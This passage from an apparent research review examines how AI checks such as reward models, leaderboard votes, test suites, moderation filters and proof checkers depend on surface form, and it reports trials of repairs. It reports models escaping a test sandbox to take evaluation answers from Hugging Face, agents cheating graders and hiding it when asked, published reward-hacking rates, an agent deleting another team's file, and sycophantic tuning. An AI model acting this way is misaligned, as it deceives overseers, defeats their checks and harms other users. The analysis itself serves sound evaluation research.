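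Form may have contributed, because flattery is partly tone. OpenAI could have tested this by showing users pairs of replies that gave the same advice with and without the praise and comparing the ratings, but its account includes no such test. The most worrying effects on its list, such as urging impulsive actions, concern what the replies said.

The episode fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues that optimization makes a property more common if that property raises the average reward, but it doesn't test the theory. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only the thumbs-up signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so it is unclear how much any one of them contributed.

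### Style in leaderboard votes

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for one. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

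Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The researchers also counted headers, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

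In 2025, Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, added emoji and tone to the correction. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That is close to the invented 65% in the earlier list example, but it is a raw win rate, so it includes any difference in quality between the two kinds of answer.

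These votes come with the most direct measurements of form of any records here. Whether they reveal an error depends on how people use the leaderboard. A vote for a pleasant layout is valid if people want to know which answers users prefer, but the votes measure the wrong thing if people want to know which model is most accurate. Tone can even be what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them.

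A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction would then count some of the improvement as style. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated length in paired tests, people usually chose the shorter version, so Arena's voters may have favored long answers largely for their content. The two groups also judged different questions, which could explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues planned randomized trials to settle such doubts.

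### Patches that pass tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the grader's results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

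After adjusting for noise, METR found that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

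The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI-written patches as about human ones. It also depends on a sample of only 47 patches, so the 68% could easily be 13 points too high or too low. That would put the model in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

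None of these reasons suggests that the tests depended on form. Tests run the program, so renaming its variables normally does not change the result. When a patch failed to solve the problem, the tests had checked too little of its behavior. When the code was hard to read, the tests had not checked readability at all. In both cases, the tests had the wrong target. The usual complaint is that a check depends too much on form, but for code quality the maintainers cared about form and the tests did not check it.

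Tests can also depend on something like form. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects may reject other working solutions because the tests were written for one specific change. METR found little of this. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches across 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

The result agrees with Zhang's experiment, in which many wrong programs passed small test sets. Neither result shows what current agents can do. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review.

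### Moderation of dialects and languages

The best example of a form-level check comes from content moderation. In a 2021 study described by Sabadin and colleagues, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used a popular service for detecting toxic language to score tweets by well-known American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute this to "mock impoliteness", a friendly exchange of insults that helps members of a group cope with hostility. The service apparently scored these insults as real ones.

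This matches the HateCheck results, in which filters flagged most of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. But part of the problem may be missing information. A stranger who reads one tweet may not know that its author and target are friends. In an invented example from Sabadin and colleagues, a 13-year-old receives a message asking them not to tell their mother about a chat. The sender could be an unknown adult, or an older sibling planning a surprise. The words are identical, so no check that receives only the message can be right in both cases.

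Biased labels are another cause. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators labeled a tweet offensive significantly less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Some of the models' errors therefore reproduced the annotators' errors, and a model that matched the original labels perfectly would still make them.

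The drag queen study measured scores, not whether a platform removed the posts. Accounts of missed harm do describe what happened on platforms, but they contain less about the cause. An assessment that Facebook commissioned concluded that, before 2018, the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta's moderation systems had failed to detect and respond appropriately to content targeting Tigrayans during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified that content.

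These failures could have come from a filter that relied on familiar vocabulary, from having no working filter for a language, or from having too few people to act on what a filter flagged. Researchers who built hate-speech datasets for 15 African languages noted documented cases of both absent moderation, where nobody ran a check, and censorship by keyword, which is a form-level check. Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongly flagged speech and missed harm share one cause, but they describe this as an inference, because most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations.

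### An evaluation whose answers the models obtained

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They had then obtained the evaluation's answers from the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains which checks were in place.

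The grader checked whether the final answer was correct, but not whether the model had reached it in the intended way. The public version of the benchmark checks both. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating. They believed that the grader would also examine their method, so many kept trying to cheat more convincingly, which had no effect on their scores.

A stolen answer has the same text as an honest one, so the grader could mark every answer correctly and still misjudge whether the models had solved the tasks. It should have been checking whether they had solved them, which would have required more information, such as a record of each agent's actions.

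Other checks might have caught the behavior, but OpenAI did not run them. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Its reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. When OpenAI later applied its current monitoring system to the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

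That conclusion benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behavior. The result is evidence that the models' reasoning contained the necessary information, but weaker evidence that the monitors in use in early July would have found it. Human response was also a problem. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant it was.

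Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that form played a part. The case most resembles the experiment in which a policy learned to replace its own test, where a more accurate test would not have helped either. OpenAI also found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and received a high reward. A copy behaves exactly like the original, so even a perfect check of its behavior would have accepted it.

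Task difficulty mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

### Published cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a report by the news site InternetUA (2026).

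| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates describe the agents, so they can't show how often a check fails or why. The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The space was free afterward, so a check on free space would have been accurate but would have measured the wrong thing.

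Form could still affect the rates through the detection method. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or language models to detect reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. For example, a language model that judged agents by the tone of their reports would tend to miss cheating that an agent described in a neutral, professional way. Efroni instead builds tasks with known opportunities to cheat, so a program can detect when an agent uses one.

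If Gray Swan flagged only 0.8% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, at most 0.8% of the runs can be false alarms. Low rates don't limit how much cheating was missed, because a model that cheats undetectably would get the same score as one that cheats rarely. Asking the model is unlikely to reveal the missed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

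### How these records came to exist

These cases are public because somebody noticed a problem and published it, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Larger collections have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and warns that they are reports, not verified events. A language model sorted them into categories that can overlap, labeling 43.4% as overeagerness, 9.1% as sycophancy, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower, covering 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

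These collections record what agents did. A user can see that an agent deleted a file, but usually can't see which check failed to prevent it, or whether that check responded to the wording of the agent's report. A low count of form-related failures in such a collection would therefore be weak evidence that these failures are rare.

Organizations also have a stake in how they describe their own failures. OpenAI presents the GPT-4o update as a mistake in weighing evidence and the Hugging Face incident partly as a gap in coverage. Both explanations imply that its existing tools would work if it used them better. The explanations may be correct, and both accounts include embarrassing details that OpenAI could have left out. Outside review helps, but the organization may limit what reviewers examine. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events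 of July 7 to 13, which excludes the warning signs in May.

Government evaluators have searched their own records more systematically. CAISI, the AI evaluation center at the US standards agency NIST, built a language-model tool to look for cheating in its past agent evaluations. Its staff reviewed every case of successful cheating that it reported, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed others.

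The most serious of these incidents, at OpenAI, seem to have resulted from wrong targets and from checks that nobody ran. The strongest evidence that form explains failures comes from the leaderboard votes and the drag queens' accounts, where researchers compared large numbers of scores. This difference may reflect how people discover failures more than how often each kind occurs. A single vote for a longer answer looks like a reasonable choice, and a single flagged insult like a reasonable mistake, so a dependence on form becomes visible only when someone compares many verdicts, which incident reports rarely do.

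## Trials of repairs that remove a check's dependence on form

A developer who knows that a check depends on a feature of form can correct the score afterward, change the training data or objective, or edit the trained model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples, the shorter grading prompt for a safety judge and the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' training data all reduced the errors they targeted. Repairs in other trials had similar success. But a repair that passes its own test can still worsen the policy trained with the repaired check.

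### Subtracting a feature from the score

The simplest repair corrects the reward model's output without changing the model. To correct for length, a developer can subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character in the answer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 per character on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. They also tested a method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues that estimates the correction from data by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of many answers by length. The method treats this curve as the effect of length and subtracts it.

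They used RM-Bench, a benchmark with an Easy part, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a Hard part, where the worse answer does. A reward model that ignored style should be about equally accurate on both, so the gap in accuracy roughly measures how much a model depends on style.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
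| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, fitted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 32.8 |
| GRM, fitted curve | 69.5% | 67.0% | 2.6 |

The fitted curve nearly closed GRM's gap. It overcorrected FsfairX, turning a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the rise from 50% to 80% on the Hard part would be misleading on its own. The curve may include some of the effect of quality, which could explain the overcorrection.

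Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected scores to choose training data for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. With GRM, the fixed penalty made the model's answers 28% shorter. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the repair helped depends on how much of a longer answer's value the length adjustment removes.

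### Training on matched pairs

A developer can also make a feature useless for predicting the label by including it in training examples of both classes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI, applies this method to a guard model that reads users' requests. The developers wrote safety rules with 2,940 narrow subcategories and used them to generate about 1.26 million training requests.

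For a harmful subcategory such as arson, the rules list words that harmful and legitimate requests share, such as "accelerant", and the legitimate uses that a filter is most likely to mistake for harm, such as fire investigation. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless mirror of it. The mirror keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but has a legitimate purpose from a list of nine, including law, history, journalism and forensic work. It can't ask for operational detail, and the developers check that any statutes or cases it names are real.

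They also apply the same changes of layout and framing to both sides of each pair, so that a code block or a fictional setting doesn't predict the label. They keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise the guard could do well on a test request because it had trained on the other request in its pair.

The smaller of the two guards in *HaloGuard 1.0*, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards, a 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. The small guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger guard, with 4 billion parameters, reached an F1 of about 92, but the paper gives two sets of error rates for it. In one table it wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless requests and missed 7.7%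 of harmful ones, and in another the rates are 3.5% and 9.6%, so it is unclear which kind of error the larger guard reduced.

This comparison can't show how much the mirrors helped, because the guards also differ in their base models, rules and other training data. The developers used requests from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two Aegis datasets as style examples, and the test portions of those datasets are four of the seven benchmarks. The small guard's largest leads were on WildGuard and ToxicChat, so training on similar data may explain part of those leads. XSTest would test the mirrors more directly, but it isn't one of the seven benchmarks, and its prompts were also among the training sources.

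The developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guards disagreed with a benchmark. By the developers' rules, the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent wrong flags. Nearly all the apparent wrong flags were therefore real errors, of the kind the mirrors should prevent.

A clearer example of a shortcut involved language. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful requests, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair. In a later test, the small guard wrongly flagged 22.5% of harmless requests in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones.

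*HaloGuard 1.0* partly attributes the high rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to a low share of harmful examples. Its figures don't support this, since harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Including both harmful and harmless examples in a language was evidently not enough to make the guard work well in that language.

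### Limiting the information about form

Matched pairs require new texts. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, instead change the training objective so that the reward model carries less information about a chosen feature. In terms of mutual information, they maximize

I(preference; question and answers) − λ · I(preference; b),

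where b is a label such as "the winning answer is longer" and λ sets the strength of the repair. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so they use bounds. For the first, this leads to the usual Bradley–Terry training.

For the second, they add a small classifier that tries to predict b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers. The penalty measures how much better the classifier predicts each pair's real label than labels from the whole batch. Suppose that the winning answer is longer in half the pairs and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 90%. The penalty is then

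ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.10.

If the classifier can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that it still fits the preferences but the classifier does worse.

Li and colleagues tested this on layout by adding misleading pairs to 71,600 ordinary ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, a bold version of an answer was preferred to the same answer in plain text, and in 1.4% a list version was preferred.

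| Training method | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard, without the misleading pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Format decoupling, an earlier repair | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Information penalty | 51.2% | 52.0% |

Misleading pairs, in which layout had nothing to do with quality, made up about 2% of the data. They were enough to make the reward model choose the formatted version around 90% of the time, and the penalty lowered that rate to nearly 50%. Deleting the pairs worked just as well, so the dependence came almost entirely from them. Layout and quality are harder to separate in real preference data.

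The penalty also raised accuracy on three parts of RewardBench by 6.5 to 8.7 points and lowered it on a fourth by 5.3 points. Deleting the misleading pairs lowered accuracy on all four parts by 3.7 to 7.6 points. That loss is surprisingly large for removing 2% of the data, so scores may vary considerably between training runs. If so, some of the penalty's gains could be due to chance.

The effect was much smaller on a length preference that nobody had planted. The correlation between length and score on RM-Bench fell from 0.533 to 0.468, still the lowest of the methods tested. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, if longer answers in the benchmark are better.

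A Llama 3.1 policy trained with the repaired reward model wrote shorter answers (679 tokens on average instead of 754) and won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. The trivia test TriviaQA alone accounts for more than three-quarters of that gain.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove a reward model's dependence on length and on an agreeing phrase at the same time. They added the phrase to some training answers, usually the winning ones, and then tested the model on pairs in which the losing answer had the phrase. In one setting, accuracy was 82.6% with standard training and 88.6% when they penalized only information about the phrase. Penalizing information about length as well reduced accuracy to 84.4%, erasing most of the gain. With more of the training data contaminated, adding the length penalty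 lowered accuracy by only about one point.

### Changing the model's internals

Another approach edits a reward model after training. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. Their method, CIRM, sets those neurons to their median values from a sample of 500 examples when the model scores an answer. These neurons then have the same values for both answers in a pair, so they can't pass on any difference in form.

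In one example, FsfairX scored a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves slightly higher than a plain, correct one. The intervention, which changed fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, reversed the order.

The method had little effect on RM-Bench as a whole. The gap between the Easy and Hard parts fell from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and rose from 38.6 to 39.9 for FsfairX. A likely reason for the small effect is that other neurons carry the same information. Unlike the length corrections, the method did not cause large losses on the Easy part.

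Most policies trained on preferences from the edited models improved. With GRM, the Llama policy's win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, while a Gemma policy's fell from 57.2% to 56.6%. The Llama policy's answers didn't become shorter, so a weaker preference for length probably doesn't explain its gain.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as w · h plus a constant. Here h is the list of numbers that represents the answer, and w contains a weight for each number. For each feature, they estimate a direction C in which h changes as the feature changes. They then remove some of w's component in that direction:

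w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C.

At λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on a validation set by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, they rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. The ranking doesn't require knowing which answers people prefer.

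Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the Hard part of RM-Bench. Average accuracy also rose by 6.9 points on another benchmark and by 18.0 points, from about 33% to about 51%, on a set of human votes that went against style. On these difficult pairs, the edits removed a strong tendency to choose the wrong answer but left the models hardly better than guessing.

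The main comparison omits the Easy part of RM-Bench, and the fitted curve showed that a repair that reverses a preference can do very well on the Hard part alone. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to train policies. An independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found the policies' responses less verbose and less sycophantic, with similar quality. This is stronger evidence that the repair is useful, but it doesn't cover confidence, which reward models also often favor.

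### Removing one feature can shift another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens to other features of form when a developer removes a check's dependence on one of them. The policy may start to exploit a different feature, a failure they call "reward bias substitution".

They begin with a regression on a fixed set of answers, the audit data. It splits the reward model's score R into measured features φ, each with a weight g, and a remainder:

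R = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder.

The repair is a projection that subtracts one term, so the new score is R − g₁φ₁. On the audit data, this sets the first feature's weight to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The repair will therefore always pass a test of that weight on the same data, whatever happens in training.

Suppose that φ₁ is length and φ₂ is confidence, both measured in standard deviations, and that their reward weights are 0.5 and 0.3. In the reference policy's answers, their correlation is −0.6, perhaps because hedges and qualifications take up space. If the features are normally distributed, training shifts the average of each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other weight, all divided by β. At β = 1, the shifts are:

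length: 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32

confidence: 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0

The policy's answers become longer but no more confident, because the reward for length exactly cancels the reward for confidence. After the developer removes the length weight, the shifts are:

length: 0 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18

confidence: 0.3 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.3

The new policy writes shorter answers than the reference policy and sounds more confident. The preference for confidence had the same weight, 0.3, before the repair, but pressure toward long, hedged answers hid it until the repair removed that pressure.

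### Why fixed audit data cannot settle the outcome

More confidence isn't necessarily harmful, so Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the policy's true quality and its other features of form.

| True quality | No other feature of form shifts | Another feature of form shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
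| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A repair's place in the table can also depend on the audit data, since different data can give a different weight to subtract.

No score computed on fixed audit data can distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the audit includes the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the audit data, the reward model and the repair the same, and changes only the reference policy from which training starts.

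To show how this works, we can add quality to the two-feature example as a third feature with a weight of 1. Removing the length weight of 0.5 then changes average confidence and average quality each by −0.5 times that feature's correlation with length in the reference policy's answers.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
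| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Successful repair |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.6 | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

The audit data are the same in every row, so the audit scores are also the same. Auditing the reference policy's own answers would reveal the correlations in this simple case, but standard reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers from elsewhere. The theorem shows that an audit can mislead a developer, but it does not show how often this happens.

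### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
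| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The lower AUC means the policy's stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels.

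The run doesn't fully establish how the length penalty raised the model's stated confidence relative to its accuracy. The penalty directly discourages hedges because they add length, and it may also discourage words that help the model reach the right answer. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, so bolder wording is probably the smaller part of the problem.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly in these runs, although it can also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people Reddit users had judged at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could plausibly favor such replies.

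The damage also differs between setups. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3.1 policy trained with a length penalty scored 15 points higher than the baseline on TriviaQA but 7 points lower on MMLU. A developer who tested only one of these abilities could miss a loss in the other.

### Published repairs and the evidence for them

Lamparth and colleagues retested the fitted curve on five reward models. Across pooled answers to questions from AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four most modern reward models now tended to give higher scores to shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias toward longer answers.

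Comparing answers to the same question matters more, because a policy selects among answers to a single question. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers improved quality on AlpacaEval in two cases and lowered it in two. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

They then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that a repair had succeeded without shifting another feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the retests. Another 12 reported better quality in the resulting policy but didn't track a stated set of other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. None measured the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of these repairs may still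 have worked despite the missing evidence.

### Testing the newly trained policy

A repair should therefore pass a test on new answers from the policy it helped to train. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the outcome can be classified correctly by measuring how true quality and the other features of form change between the policies trained before and after the repair. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with two reference policies from different model families. A short training run or a system that picks the best of several answers is enough for the test.

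In the two-feature example, a developer who measured only length would find that the repair had lowered it by 0.5 and might stop there. Measuring confidence would show that it had risen by 0.3, and measuring correctness would show whether the answers had also become better or worse. These measurements cover only the features on the developer's list, so a policy could pass while shifting toward an unlisted feature, such as jargon or flattery.

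## Trials of checks that run, prove or itemise the answer

A repaired reward model still scores an answer from its text, so a policy may learn to exploit another feature of form. Developers can avoid some of this risk by running the answer, requiring a proof that a program can verify, or splitting one broad judgment into many narrow ones. Each method relies on material that a person or model must write first, such as tests, a formal statement or a list of criteria, and audits have found many errors in this material.

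### Unit tests as a sample of behavior

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it checks only that input. If a wrong program fails on 1% of possible inputs and the tests draw their inputs at random, the chance that n tests all miss the error is 0.99ⁿ. That is 97% for 3 tests and 35% for 105, roughly the numbers of tests in Zhang's weak and strong test sets. Programmers usually do better than random by choosing awkward inputs, but models' pass rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, still fell by up to 28.9% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, according to Gupta and Joshi. Most of these errors had been missed because nobody tried an input that exposed them, rather than because of Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect test for every program.

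*SWE-Universe* (2026), a project that builds coding tasks for training, uses language models to write the test scripts. Some of these scripts never run the program and only search a patch for expected pieces of code. *SWE-Universe* rejects these form-level checks because a wrong patch can contain the expected code too.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that a wrong patch can pass. For 49 tasks, a language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch on further inputs alongside the reference patch, the fix the project had adopted.

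| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the problem description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, since a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. The rates depend as much on the attacking model as on the tests. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, and Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%. That figure was too high because 3 of the 14 tasks it was based on had accepted only the correct fix.

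An attack shows what wrong work a test suite would accept, but models may submit far less of it in ordinary use. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent, and found that 6.9% were wrong fixes. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models were wrong. Language models made all of these judgments, and Rajan treats the DeepSWE figure as a lower bound. Another audit, which used different rules and runs, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE results.

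Estimates for SWE-bench vary widely too. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an agent's patches were wrong but passed the tests, and another in which 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

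But stricter tests can reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to particular behavior of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. The original benchmark had the same fault. An audit of 138 tasks that models solved inconsistently found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full benchmark.

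### Tests that models write

Writing better tests by hand is slow, so developers ask language models to do it. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches from the audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected correct code. The reasons included a wrong import path and a condition that contradicted the function's documentation.

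In a run where nobody first tried the new tests on the reference patch, another language model reviewed the tests and reported that they had repaired seven of eight faulty tasks. Running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs. Rajan therefore counts a new test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Under that rule, models produced a usable test for 290 of 324 wrong patches from the agent's training data.

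One reference patch is a small sample of correct solutions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran model-written test suites against many correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of the suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

When the answer is a table of numbers, a program can generate changed-meaning tests without a model. Rajan damaged the reference outputs for 40 science tasks in 780 ways, for example by scaling values or shuffling rows. The graders for 35 tasks accepted no clearly wrong output whose errors exceeded their stated precision. One of the other five accepted a table whose main results were missing, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value. Models that tried to cheat had failed against all five of these graders, so simple damage can reveal grader errors that an attack misses.

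### What a proof checker certifies

A proof can cover every case, including inputs that no tester would think of. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a core program called the kernel does this checking, but someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant.

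Small slips can change what a formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Subtraction causes similar errors. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0, and the claim that (n − 5) + 5 = n fails at n = 3, where the left side is 5.

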